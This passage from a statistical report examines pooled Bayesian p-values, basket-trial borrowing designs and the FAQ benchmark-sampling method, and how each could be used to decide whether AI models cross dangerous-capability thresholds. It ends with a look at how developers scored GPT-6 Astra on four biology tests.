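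A simulation shows how a method behaves under the departures from the pooling model that the analyst chose, but not whether real AI models depart from it in the same ways. One simulated case with a 30% false-alarm rate disproves a general 5% guarantee, but a hundred good results do not prove one. Estimated false-alarm rates also vary by chance. An estimate of 5% is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 artificial data sets, and to within about 4 with 100.

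### Borrowing from neighbours with the wrong model

Hoff simulated a search for signals along a line of 1,000 positions, such as sites on a chromosome. The true value at each position was −1, 0 or 1, and each measurement had a standard error of 1, so individual signals were weak. The signals came in stretches of neighbouring positions with the same value, averaging about 40 positions.

The pooling model was deliberately wrong. It assumed that each true value is normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the two neighbouring values. This implies that the values drift gradually, but the simulated values stayed level and then jumped. For each position, Hoff fitted the model to the other 999 and computed a FAB p-value. Hoff then used BH to select discoveries with a target false discovery rate of 20%.

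On average, 574 of the 1,000 null hypotheses were true, so BH with independent p-values should have a false discovery rate of about 0.574 × 20% = 11.5%. Over 100 data sets, the rate was 10.6% with ordinary p-values and 10.8% with FAB p-values. An average data set had 426 true signals, of which BH found 2% (roughly 9) with ordinary p-values and 7.7% (roughly 33) with FAB p-values. In every data set, it found at least as many signals with FAB p-values as with ordinary ones.

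BH therefore worked with FAB p-values here, but this is only one pattern of signals, with one kind of dependence.

The neighbours helped because they indicated the likely direction of a signal. In a very large data set with the same share of signals, BH would find about 1% of them with ordinary two-sided p-values and about 7% with one-sided p-values that were always in the correct direction. Using the wrong pooling model therefore helped about as much as knowing every signal's direction in advance. This fourfold gain would not carry over to danger flags, because a developer looking for danger already knows the direction.

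Hoff also tried the shortcut of fitting the pooling model, which has four parameters, once to all 1,000 measurements. The false discovery rate was again about 10.8%, and the p-values for true null hypotheses were very close to uniform. One measurement in a thousand can have little effect on the estimates of four parameters. With ten model-task pairs, or a pooling model with dozens of parameters, one measurement could have much more influence, and refitting the model for each pair would be safer.

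### Small samples with success-or-failure data

Hoff's second simulation tested the large-sample version of the method. Hoff used logistic regression to estimate the effects of 30 variables on a binary outcome. Fifteen of the variables had no effect, and the other 15 had equal positive effects. Hoff generated 5,000 data sets at each of four sample sizes, and made the effects smaller in the larger samples so that they stayed about equally hard to detect. The tests had a nominal level of 5%.

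| Observations | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, FAB | Power, ordinary | Power, FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7% | 6% | 29% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 6% | 31% | 42% |
| 800 | 5% | 5% | 32% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 5% | 5% | 32% | 44% |

The extra false alarms in the smaller samples come from the normal approximation, which affects the ordinary test at least as much as the FAB test. With 200 observations and 30 variables, there are fewer than seven observations per effect.

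The pooling model was close to the truth in this simulation. It allowed some effects to be exactly zero and gave the others a normal distribution. (Hoff proves that adding such a group of zeros to the prior leaves the FAB test unchanged for a given μ and τ.) The simulation is therefore good evidence about the approximation, but little evidence about what happens when the pooling model is wrong.

The real effects were about 1.5 standard errors in size. A one-sided 5% test detects an effect of that size about 44% of the time, and the FAB test had the same power with 1,600 observations. Here too, pooling raised power about as much as knowing the effects' direction in advance would have.

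### Learning the shape of the noise

Ignatiadis and Ma used simulations to test their partially Bayes p-values, which pool information about the noise but not about the true scores. Each data set had 10,000 cases with 12 measurements per case, and the null hypothesis was true for 90% of the cases. They used five noise distributions, with tails ranging from heavier than the normal distribution's to much lighter, and repeated each setting 100 times.

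The simulations compared four p-values. The first came from the ordinary t-test. The second pooled the variances but assumed normal noise. The third also pooled the variances, but used a noise shape estimated from all the cases. The fourth was an ideal p-value based on the true shape and variance of the noise, which an analyst would not know in practice.

The t-test raised too many false alarms when the noise had light tails. Outliers inflate the estimated standard error, which makes the t-test reject less often, and light-tailed noise produces few outliers. The p-value that pooled variances but assumed normality controlled its false-alarm rate when every case had the same variance, but raised too many false alarms with light-tailed noise when the variances differed. The p-value that estimated the shape of the noise distribution controlled its false-alarm rate throughout. Its power was almost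 the same as the ideal p-value's when the variances were equal and somewhat lower when they differed.

A wrong assumption about the noise thus led to extra false alarms, and a more flexible pooling model removed them. However, every simulated case had noise of the same symmetric shape, as the flexible method assumes, so the simulations did not test what happens if a few cases have noise of a different shape. The error rates are also averages over all the true null hypotheses, so they do not show how often the method raised false alarms for the noisiest cases, where pooling variances is most likely to go wrong.

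### Basket trials

Basket trials test one drug in small groups of patients, each group with a different tumour type. They are the closest medical analogue to testing many AI models with a few attempts each, with groups corresponding to models and patients to attempts. For each group, doctors count the patients who respond and test whether the response rate is above a null rate at which the drug would be of no interest. A group in which the drug works is called active and corresponds to a dangerous model.

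Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2025), in *Utility-based optimization of Fujikawa’s basket trial design*, published the plan of a comparison study before running it. In the study itself, Sauer and colleagues tuned a design that Kei Fujikawa and colleagues had proposed in 2020. The design first analyses each group alone. With a uniform prior, r responders among n patients give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + n − r for the group's true rate. It then adds the other groups' data, so the distribution for group i becomes

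Beta( Σ wᵢⱼ(1 + rⱼ), Σ wᵢⱼ(1 + nⱼ − rⱼ) ), summed over all groups j.

A group's own data have a weight of 1. Another group's weight is (1 − D)^ε, where D measures how much the two groups' separate distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The design sets any weight at or below a cutoff τ (not a standard deviation here) to zero. A large ε or τ therefore restricts borrowing to groups with very similar results. The design declares a group active if the probability that its rate exceeds the null rate is at least λ, often 0.99.

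Baumann's *Reproduce Results From Fujikawa et al. (2020)* works through an example with three groups of 15 patients, a null rate of 20%, ε = 2 and τ = 0.5.

| Responders | Probability that the rate exceeds 20%, group alone | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 of 15 | 91.8% | 99.4% |
| 7 of 15 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The first group is too different from the other two for the design to pool any of its data with theirs. The design adds 78% of the third group's data to the second group's, and vice versa, so it treats the second group as if it had about 10.5 responders among 27 patients. This puts the second group above the 99% cutoff, although an ordinary exact test of its own 5 responders gives a p-value of 0.16.

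### Three groups of 24 patients

The study's main example has three groups of 24 patients. The true response rate is 20% in an inactive group and 50% in an active one. As a benchmark, Sauer and colleagues ran a separate one-sided test at the 2.5% level in each group. That test requires at least 10 responders to declare a group active, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1.3% and a power of 85%, regardless of how many other groups are active.

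Fujikawa and colleagues had suggested two default settings. Both use ε = 2 and λ = 0.99, but the first has no minimum weight and the second has a minimum of 0.5. When all three groups are inactive, the first looks safer. Baumann's calculation for the original design gives it a false-alarm rate of 2.2% per group and a 3.6% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 3.2% and 6.3% for the second. (False alarms tend to arrive together. When the first default raises any, it flags 1.8 of the three groups on average.)

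With two active groups and one inactive group, the ranking of the two defaults reverses. The first default lets the inactive group borrow from the active ones even when their results differ, so the false-alarm rate becomes very high. The second default prevents most of this borrowing, and the rate rises only moderately. An analyst who checked only the case with no active groups would have preferred the first default, which is the worse setting.

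Sauer and colleagues then searched by computer for the best ε, τ and λ under twelve different goals. They graded the results by the chance of at least one false alarm, which is nominally 7.3% for three separate 2.5% tests. A result is "conservative" if this chance is at most 1.5 times the nominal value in every scenario and "moderate" if it is at most twice, provided no single group's false-alarm rate exceeds 20%. It is "too liberal" if the chance is more than three times the nominal value (22%) in at least one scenario.

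| Goal of the tuning, averaged over scenarios | Borrowing chosen | λ | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct decisions | Broad | 0.99 | Too liberal |
| Most correct decisions, with a penalty if any group's false-alarm rate reaches 20% | Broad | 0.999 | Moderate |
| Best chance of at least one correct flag | Only between very similar groups | 0.99 | Conservative |
| The same, minus the chance of a false flag | None | 0.99 | Same as separate tests |

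The goals in the first three rows all also limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% when no group is active. This limit did not prevent the "too liberal" result in the first row. The penalty in the second row did prevent it, but the stricter cutoff led to fewer correct decisions when only one group was active.

### False alarms by number of active groups

Baumann, Sauer and Kieser (2023, *A Basket Trial Design Based on Power Priors*) give exact figures for a similar trial with four groups of 20 patients, a null rate of 15% and a rate of 40% in active groups. They tuned nine borrowing methods to give about a 5% chance of any false alarm when no group was active. The table shows Fujikawa's design and the method with the fewest false alarms, which chooses the weights that make each group's own result most probable given the borrowed data.

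| Active groups | Fujikawa: false alarms per inactive group | Fujikawa: power | Fewest false alarms: rate per inactive group | Fewest false alarms: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | – | 1.7% | – |
| 1 | 8.7% | 60% | 6.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 85% | 8.0% | 84% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 94% | 11.6% | 88% |
| 4 | – | 97% | – | 91% |

The false-alarm rate is highest when only one group is inactive, because all the data it borrows then come from active siblings. Suppose the inactive group has 5 responders among 20 patients and its three active siblings each have 8 among 20. From the group's own data alone, the probability that its response rate exceeds 15% is 92%. Adding half of each sibling's data gives 17 responders among 50 patients and raises the probability above 99.9%. If some of the siblings were also inactive, their data would pull the estimate back down.

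A separate exact test that requires 7 responders has a false-alarm rate of 2.2% and a power of 75% in every row. With one active group, it beats both borrowing methods on both measures. With two or three, Fujikawa's design has more power, but a separate test with a lower cutoff does better still. Requiring 6 responders gives 6.7% false alarms and 87% power, and requiring 5 gives 17% and 95%. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues recommend comparing methods at matched error rates, and here borrowing does worse than separate testing in that comparison.

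Borrowing does better when the groups are all alike. If all four are active, Fujikawa's design finds 97% of them, and no false alarm is possible. If none is active, its chance of any false alarm is 4.8%, compared with 8.5% for four separate tests that require 7 responders. Requiring 8 responders would reduce the separate tests' chance of a false alarm to 2.3% but lower their power to 58%.

A summary measure can hide these differences. Each of the nine methods averaged between 3.51 and 3.57 correct decisions out of four over seven scenarios, but the false-alarm rate for a single inactive group ranged from 12% to 34%.

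Groups of unequal size make false alarms more common. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) examined trials with two groups of 10 patients and three groups of 25 to 30. In a scenario where the larger groups tended to have higher response rates, Fujikawa's design had false-alarm rates above 40% in the small groups, compared with 16% to 22% for most other designs. Testing an AI model with 10 attempts would carry a similar risk if related models had 30 attempts each.

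### When no borrowing was best

Sauer and colleagues found that borrowing in Fujikawa's design worked less well with more groups, even though there is more to learn from. They considered one trial with 9 groups of 23 patients and another with 20 groups of 24. In both, the tuning goals that they compared in detail led to no borrowing at all, and only the cutoff λ still mattered.

The design does not limit the total amount of borrowed data. In the trial with 20 groups, each group has 24 patients of its own and could borrow from 456 others, so its own results might hardly count. Tuning can prevent this only by making the weights very small. Large groups also need borrowed data less. With 8 groups of 15 patients, tuning for several of the goals still led to moderate borrowing. This gave more correct decisions when many groups were active, but also more false alarms.

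Sauer and colleagues advise against borrowing in trials with at least eight groups and more than 200 patients in total. A developer with 200 model-task pairs and 40 attempts at each far exceeds both numbers. But the advice may not apply to other designs. Sauer and colleagues expect that a version with a cap on borrowed data might still benefit from some borrowing. Several of their goals also limited the chance of any false alarm to 5%, regardless of the number of groups. This is strict for 20 groups, where separate 2.5% tests would have a nominal 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

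### A guaranteed test on the same data

The trial with four groups allows a comparison between Fujikawa's design, whose error rate is tuned, and a 5% FAB test with exact binomial probabilities, whose error rate is guaranteed. When one group is inactive and its three siblings are active, Fujikawa's design flags the inactive group 29% of the time. The FAB test would flag it at most 2.2% of the time, because it would require at least 7 responders however strongly the siblings pointed upwards. Its power for an active group would be at most 75%, compared with 94% for Fujikawa's design. If the siblings pointed downwards with b = −1, the FAB test would require 8 responders and its power would fall to 58%.

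The tuned design sets λ once, using trials in which no group is active, and keeps that value when the siblings are active. Its 5% level therefore applies only to the case used for tuning, whereas the FAB guarantee holds in every row of the table.

Tuning over more scenarios helps, as the penalty in the three-group trial showed, but it protects only against the scenarios included. In six of Sauer and colleagues' seven sets, every group's true rate was one of just two values, and the worst case might involve a rate in between. Asano, Sato and Hirakawa (2023), in *Practical basket design for binary outcomes with control of family-wise error rate*, criticise existing hierarchical designs for calibrating their error rates by simulation under selected scenarios. They instead derive formulas for the error rates of a two-stage design, so that the chance of any false alarm can be controlled by theory.

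The choice of scenarios also affects how far to trust published comparisons. Baumann (2024), in *baskexact*, notes that many basket designs have been evaluated only in the papers that proposed them, and calls for neutral comparisons. His software makes these easier for small trials because it works through every possible result (25³ = 15,625 for three groups of 24 patients), which removes random error. But the calculation is exact only for the true rates the user enters. A developer who tunes a pooled danger test should therefore include a harmless model among dangerous relatives, vary the relatives' success rates, and give the harmless model fewer attempts than the others.

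## Analyses of real data from schools, genes and AI benchmarks

Real data can depart from the pooling model in ways that nobody thought to simulate. But analysts usually don't know which null hypotheses are true in real data, so they can't count the false alarms. If a pooled method gives more small p-values than the ordinary test, analysts can't tell from the counts alone whether it has more power or raises more false alarms.

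AI benchmarks are an exception. When thousands of models have answered every question, an analyst can hide most of one model's answers, estimate its score from the rest, and compare the estimate with its score on all the questions.

### Reading scores in 684 schools

Hoff analysed reading scores from the 2002 Educational Longitudinal Study, which tested small samples of tenth-grade students in US high schools. The median sample was 21 students and the largest was 50. The test's designers intended a national average score of 50. For each of 684 schools, the null hypothesis was that all its students, if tested, would average exactly 50.

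Hoff formed the prior for each school by fitting a regression to the other 683. The regression predicted a school's average from its enrolment, region, participation in a free-lunch programme, type (public, Catholic or other private) and setting (urban, suburban or rural). The FAB p-value was smaller than the ordinary one for 529 schools, or 77%. But only 21 more schools had p-values below 0.05 with the FAB method than with the ordinary one (316 compared with 295).

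If scores within each school are normally distributed, both tests reject a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time. Both therefore have the same expected number of false alarms, at most 34, and any expected increase in rejections consists of correct ones. This follows from the proof rather than the counts. It would be hard to test with these data, because few schools, if any, average exactly 50, so nearly every null hypothesis is probably false.

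A more realistic error is to conclude that a school's true average is above 50 when it is below, or the reverse. If the true average is just below 50, the ordinary 5% test leads to this error at most 2.5% of the time. The FAB test can lead to it almost 5% of the time if similar schools score well, because nearly all of its α is then allocated to high results.

Hoff also tested whether students from better-off families in these schools scored higher, adjusting for sex, parents' education and whether English was their first language. The estimates for different schools were correlated because they shared these adjustments, so Hoff removed the correlation before forming each prior. The pooling model was a single normal distribution for all schools. There were 245 FAB p-values below 0.05, compared with 188 ordinary ones, an increase of 30%.

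The gain was larger because nearly all the effects were positive. They varied little around a clearly positive average, which made b large and the FAB p-values almost one-sided. For schools with positive estimates, the FAB p-values were close to half the ordinary ones. Only one school with a negative estimate had a FAB p-value below 0.05.

For a positive estimate, the one-sided p-value is always smaller than the FAB p-value. An analyst testing only for positive effects would therefore have found at least 244 schools without pooling. As in Hoff's simulations, pooling gave the two-sided test roughly the power of a one-sided test in the right direction.

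Hoff acknowledges that the FAB test had lost most of its power to detect a negative effect in any one school, but notes that the data gave little sign of such effects. That is a reasonable defence for a survey of schools, but it is less reassuring for a developer with a family of safe models, who is worried about the first dangerous one.

### Gene activity in Crohn's disease

Ignatiadis and Ma reanalysed a study of 12 patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. Each patient gave two tissue samples from the colon, one inflamed and one healthy-looking. For each of 16,125 genes, this gives 12 differences in activity, and the null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero. The original researchers used t-tests and selected genes with p-values of 0.001 or less. If no gene differed, about 16 would pass that cutoff by chance.

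Ignatiadis and Ma compared the t-test with the two partially Bayes methods from their simulations, one that assumes normal noise and one that learns the noise's shape. Both selected more than twice as many genes as the t-test, and the one that learns the shape selected slightly more. Both were also more likely than the t-test to select genes whose measurements varied a lot, and less likely to select genes whose measurements happened to lie close together.

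The spread of the large p-values suggests that the extra genes are not mostly false alarms. If most genes are unaffected, the large p-values should be spread evenly, and for all three methods they roughly were. But this is a weak check on a cutoff of 0.001, because the smallest p-values include both real differences and false alarms.

The other evidence is the shape of the noise, which matters because the simulations showed that the method that assumes normal noise can fail when the noise has light tails. In the Crohn's data, the normal curve lay entirely within the 99% bands around the estimated noise shape, so the data don't contradict the normal assumption. But a few genes could still have noise unlike the rest. The theory also treats the genes as independent, although all the measurements come from the same 12 patients.

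Pooling a bias is harder to check. In the experiments on magnetic fields and chicken brains, Ignatiadis and Ma's p-values fell between those obtained by subtracting the sham result and those obtained by ignoring it. Most were closer to the latter, because most estimated biases were small compared with the noise. With 38 experiments whose true effects are unknown, nobody can tell whether the smaller p-values were justified.

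### Estimating a benchmark score from part of the questions

Suppose a developer has a benchmark of 12,000 questions and can afford to ask a new model only 1,200. The developer wants to know the share of all 12,000 that the model would get right, and has records of how thousands of older models did. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a method for this called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). It works as follows:

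1. Fit a pooling model to the older models' results. Each model i gets a list of numbers uᵢ that represents its abilities, and each question j gets a list vⱼ of the same length that represents what it demands. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ·vⱼ)), where uᵢ·vⱼ is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Statisticians call this a factor model.
2. Start the new model's abilities at the average of the older models'. This gives a predicted probability p̂ⱼ for every question.
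3. Draw a question at random, giving each question j a probability qⱼ. Early on, favour questions that would reveal most about the new model's abilities. Later, favour questions whose outcome is hard to predict. Always spread a fixed share of the probability, typically 5%, evenly over all the questions.
4. Ask the question, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With N questions in the benchmark, calculate a provisional estimate of the score: φ = (average of all p̂ⱼ) + (z − p̂)/(N·q), where p̂ and q belong to the question just drawn.
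5. Update the new model's abilities and the predictions, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.
6. Average the values of φ. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

The second term of φ corrects the predictions. Suppose a benchmark has four questions and the new model would get two of them right. Its true score is 50%, but the predictions average 60%.

| Question | Predicted chance of a right answer | Actual answer | Chance of drawing this question | Estimate if drawn |
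|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Right | 20% | 72.5% |
| B | 90% | Wrong | 20% | −52.5% |
| C | 50% | Right | 40% | 91.3% |
| D | 10% | Wrong | 20% | 47.5% |

A single estimate can be wildly off and even negative. But weighted by the chances of drawing each question, the four estimates average exactly 50%. This is true for any predictions, because

Σ qⱼ · [p̄ + (zⱼ − p̂ⱼ)/(N·qⱼ)] = p̄ + (1/N) · Σ (zⱼ − p̂ⱼ) = (1/N) · Σ zⱼ,

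where p̄ is the average prediction. The predictions cancel and leave the true score. The estimate is therefore unbiased at any budget, however badly the factor model describes the new model. The accuracy of the predictions affects only how much φ varies from draw to draw.

The FAB proof requires b to be independent of the direct data. Here the corresponding condition is that the predictions and drawing probabilities may depend on earlier answers but not on the answer to the question being drawn. This is easier to ensure because the method treats the new model's answers as fixed, so the only randomness in the guarantee comes from the evaluator's draws. Similar training data or shared mistakes can make models' answers alike, but they can't affect the draws.

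For the interval to be valid, the estimate must be unbiased and the average of the φ values must be approximately normal. Wu and colleagues prove approximate normality for large budgets under some conditions, mainly that the variance stabilizes and that no single draw dominates the average. The evenly spread 5% helps prevent any draw from dominating, because it keeps every correction below 1/0.05 = 20 in size.

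Coverage can be guaranteed for a limited number of questions, but the guarantee is too weak to use. With 1,200 questions, a standard inequality gives an interval that extends about 1.57 on either side of the estimate, although scores can only lie between 0 and 1. Coverage with realistic numbers of questions therefore has to be checked on data.

### Results for 2,200 newer models

Wu and colleagues took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results for about 4,400 models. They made two question banks, one with the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the other with 9,574 questions from five other benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, used the older 2,200 as historical data and tested the method on the newer 2,200. For each newer model, they let the method use between 2.5% and 25% of the questions and repeated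 the procedure 100 times, which gives about 220,000 intervals for each bank at each percentage.

With the full history, FAQ gave intervals as narrow as those from four to five times as many questions drawn uniformly at random. With 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions, for example, its interval was as narrow as one from 7,515 random questions. The strongest alternative with a coverage guarantee needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as FAQ to give equally narrow intervals. This comparison gave the alternative an advantage, because Wu and colleagues picked it after seeing its results on the newer models.

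The comparison with the strongest alternative is probably the better guide. In Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling, the number of questions varies by chance, which makes the estimate less precise than asking a fixed number would. If their reported gains use this formula, a fivefold gain for a model that scores 30% corresponds to about a 3.5-fold gain over a fixed number of random questions.

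Coverage was close to 95%. At the smallest budgets, about 240 and 300 questions, it fell short by less than one percentage point, probably because the normal approximation is less accurate there.

Average coverage can hide failures, as it does for empirical Bayes intervals. Wu and colleagues therefore plotted each newer model's coverage, using 7.5% of the questions, against its release date and its true score, and found no systematic pattern. This is good evidence that coverage does not decline as models get further from the historical data, or for models with middling scores, where uncertainty is greatest. It is weaker evidence about any one model, because a single model's coverage has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 100 repetitions, and the trend lines average over 501 models at a time.

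The most direct evidence on a wrong pooling model comes from dividing the newer models into four groups by how well the factor model predicted their answers before any questions were asked. In the worst-predicted group, the predictions were right about 66% of the time, and uniform sampling would have needed 2.6 times as many questions to match FAQ. In the best-predicted group, they were right about 80% of the time, and uniform sampling would have needed 5.4 times as many. A bad fit reduced the savings but not the coverage, which was between 94.6% and 94.8% in all four groups.

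### Damaged and missing histories

Wu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the older models' records and repeated the test on the bank of 9,574 questions. The table shows how many uniformly drawn questions each FAQ question was then worth, on average.

| Damage to the older models' records | Newer models tested | Gain with 2.5% of questions | With 7.5% | With 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the Qwen2.5 family (131 models) | 321 from that family | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
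| Reversed 84% of that family's results | 321 from that family | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Removed the more recent half of the history | All | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Reversed 5% of all results at random | All | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Reversed 8% of the results on one benchmark | All | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Coverage stayed within 0.6 percentage points of 95% in every case. The method did slightly better with 5% of the results reversed at random than with the clean records. Wu and colleagues suggest that the errors may have made the factor model less overconfident.

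Missing records reduced the gains more than wrong records did. FAQ still clearly beat the alternatives when 12% to 42% of the history was available, but with only 0.1% it had a small advantage at most budgets and none at the two largest.

To handle a benchmark with no history, Wu and colleagues matched each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the eight MMLU-Pro questions whose text was most similar, and averaged those eight questions' numbers. FAQ then did as well as random sampling with at most 1.32 times as many questions. Even this small gain required 443 other models to tune the sampling settings. If the evaluator has no useful information about the new model or the questions, the method can't be expected to beat random sampling.

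FAQ also loses its advantage when the budget is large. Beyond roughly 10% of the questions, a variant that goes through the benchmark once in a fixed order and selects which questions to ask eventually gave narrower intervals, partly because FAQ can draw the same question twice. Wu and colleagues tried excluding questions already asked while keeping the same formulas, but at moderate and large budgets coverage fell well below 95% because the drawing probabilities in the formula no longer matched the real ones. The protection against a wrong factor model therefore depends on using the correct probabilities.

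### Why past results can help a one-sided test here

Results from related models add no power to a one-sided test on 40 attempts with the same chance of success, but they can quadruple the effective sample size on a varied benchmark. When a model repeats one task, the uncertainty comes from chance variation between attempts, which other models' results cannot reduce. Much of the uncertainty on a varied benchmark comes from which questions the evaluator happens to draw. If past results show which questions are easy, the evaluator can correct for an easy draw and ask more of the questions whose outcomes are harder to predict.

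Suppose a model has an 82% chance on a tenth of the questions and a 2% chance on the rest, for an overall rate of 10%. If the evaluator draws questions at random and ignores their difficulty, each answer contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the estimate. If the evaluator knows the chances and corrects for them, this falls to

0.1 × 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.032.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the chances pⱼ are known, it is best to draw questions in proportion to √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)). Here the evaluator would draw from the doubtful tenth 23% of the time, and the variance would fall to 0.027. Each question would then be as informative as 3.3 questions drawn uniformly at random.

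This can greatly change how often a test flags a model as dangerous. With a 10% threshold and 200 random questions, an ordinary one-sided 5% test flags a model that scores 14% about half the time. If past results make the effective sample size four times as large, the standard error halves and the same test flags the model about 95% of the time.

The gain disappears when the test consists of repeated attempts at a single task, because every attempt then has the same predicted chance of success and the evaluator has no questions to choose between.

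### A prior for the errors of an automated grader

FAB-PPI, Cortinovis and Caron's method for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions, also reduces the uncertainty in the data. When labels are scarce, most of that uncertainty is about the automated grader's average error. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses an ordinary interval for this error, while FAB-PPI uses Pratt's interval with a prior centred on zero.

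Cortinovis and Caron compare a normal prior with the "horseshoe" prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. They set the scale of both equal to the standard error of the measured grading error. With the normal prior, the pooled estimate corrects for exactly half of the measured error, however many labels the evaluator has. If a grader adds 3 percentage points to a model's success rate, 1.5 points remain even with unlimited labels. The normal prior's intervals keep their coverage in large samples but never shrink to a point. With the horseshoe prior, the estimate converges to the true value.

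Cortinovis and Caron tested this in simulations with 200 labels, using 90% intervals and 1,000 repetitions. They gave the predictions a constant bias between −1.5 and 1.5. The ordinary interval, which ignores the predictions, is about 0.33 wide in this setting, and the PPI interval is about 0.23 wide regardless of the bias. FAB-PPI's intervals were narrower than PPI's when the bias was close to zero and wider when it was moderate. As the bias grew further, the intervals based on the horseshoe prior returned to PPI's width, while those based on the normal prior kept widening.

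In another simulation, the predictions were noisy but unbiased. FAB-PPI gave narrower intervals than the corresponding version of PPI at every noise level. The prior was correct, so the result shows the possible gain but does not test how the method performs when the prior is wrong.

Cortinovis and Caron then tested the methods on real data sets in which every case had a true label. They hid most of the labels, applied each method and compared the results with the answer from the full data. For averages in data on proteins, galaxies and forests, FAB-PPI's intervals were narrower than PPI's and had comparable coverage over 1,000 random splits. A regression on healthcare data gave similar gains.

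The prior was wrong in two other data sets. In the gene data, where the predictions were heavily biased, the horseshoe version matched PPI, but the normal version gave much wider intervals. In a regression on census data, both versions did worse than PPI for one of the two quantities when there were few labels. With more labels, only the horseshoe version caught up.

The horseshoe prior is therefore the better default, although it widens the interval and so lowers power. It also does not remove all risk. A moderate bias is the worst case, because it is large enough to conflict with the prior but too small for a few labels to reveal clearly. An automated grader that is a few percentage points too lenient could easily have a bias of that size.

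### Rare successes, agent tasks and small samples

None of these analyses covers a typical dangerous-capability test. Such tests often have tasks that every earlier model has failed, and choosing questions from past results can go most wrong on those tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and a new model solves only 50, none of which any earlier model has solved. Its true score is 5%. The factor model predicts failure on those 50 tasks, so in the worst case FAQ gives each of them only its share of the 5% of sampling probability that is spread evenly over all tasks. Each draw then has a 50 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.25% chance of hitting one of the 50. Over 300 draws, the evaluator misses all 50 tasks 47% of the time and estimates a score close to zero. Each hit adds nearly 7 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but an individual result can be badly misleading.

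In practice the method would usually do better, because it starts with milder preferences between questions and updates its predictions after each success. But Wu and colleagues did not test a benchmark that almost every earlier model fails. An evaluator who fears a sudden jump in ability can spread a larger share of the draws evenly. Raising that share from 5% to 50% cuts the chance of missing all 50 tasks from 47% to 0.05%, but also reduces the gain when the predictions are good.

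Wu and colleagues say that FAQ could also be used for multi-step agent benchmarks, but they did not run any because of the infrastructure required. These benchmarks may be too small to benefit. The smallest budget in the study was about 240 questions, whereas ExploitBench has only 41 environments. With so few tasks, an evaluator can run the model on all of them, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only a few attempts at each.

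A model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so a single result is only a sample of its ability. FAQ does not measure this uncertainty, because it treats each answer as fixed. Its 95% coverage refers to the score the model would have received when its answers were recorded, not to its long-run success rate.

The normal approximation is also less accurate in small samples. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using predictions from Wu and colleagues' factor model to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a set probability, all contain the true score. The evaluator can check the interval after every question and stop when it is narrow enough. The guarantee does not depend on the factor model, but the method assumes a complete history, which few developers have for dangerous tasks.

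A danger flag also depends on one end of the interval. An interval entirely above the true score causes a false alarm, and one entirely below it leads the developer to underestimate the model. A 95% interval could miss the true score 2.5% of the time on each side, or 4.5% on one side and 0.5% on the other. Wu and colleagues report only the total miss rate. When successes are rare, the rates on the two sides differ, as the example with 50 newly solvable tasks shows.

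Correcting for many tests makes the problem harder. With 200 tests, a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires a false-alarm rate of 0.025% per test. Coverage close to 95%, or to the 90% that Cortinovis and Caron used, is little evidence about errors that rare.

The leaderboard records could test prior-informed p-values more directly. An analyst could set a threshold, hide most of each newer model's answers, and compute its FAB p-value from the remaining answers and the older models' results. The analyst would then count how often the test flags models below the threshold. Repeating this for models whose relatives all score far above the threshold would show whether the guarantee holds where pooling is most tempting and most likely to mislead.

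## What developers and evaluators do in practice

AI companies usually decide whether a model is dangerous by comparing its test scores with thresholds and then applying judgement. No pooled p-value appears in OpenAI's account of how it rated GPT-6 Astra, in the summaries of Anthropic's recent assessments, or in outside tester SecureBio's published summary of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators have published Bayesian tools that pool results, but mainly to save effort or improve estimates.

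### Four biology tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for a "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could help a novice pursue a known pathogen. Each test has an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' performance. The threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile for three of the tests, and the score of the experts' most common answers for the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge.

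| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right | One-sided p-value for the last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | under 0.001 |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 0.97 |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 0.03 |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | under 0.001 |

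The p-values come from the ordinary binomial test, not from OpenAI. The test treats each question as an independent attempt. OpenAI compares the scores with the thresholds directly and mentions no correction for running four tests, although it gives 95% intervals for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals). As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds. It is considering retiring two of those three tests because they may now be too easy for models.

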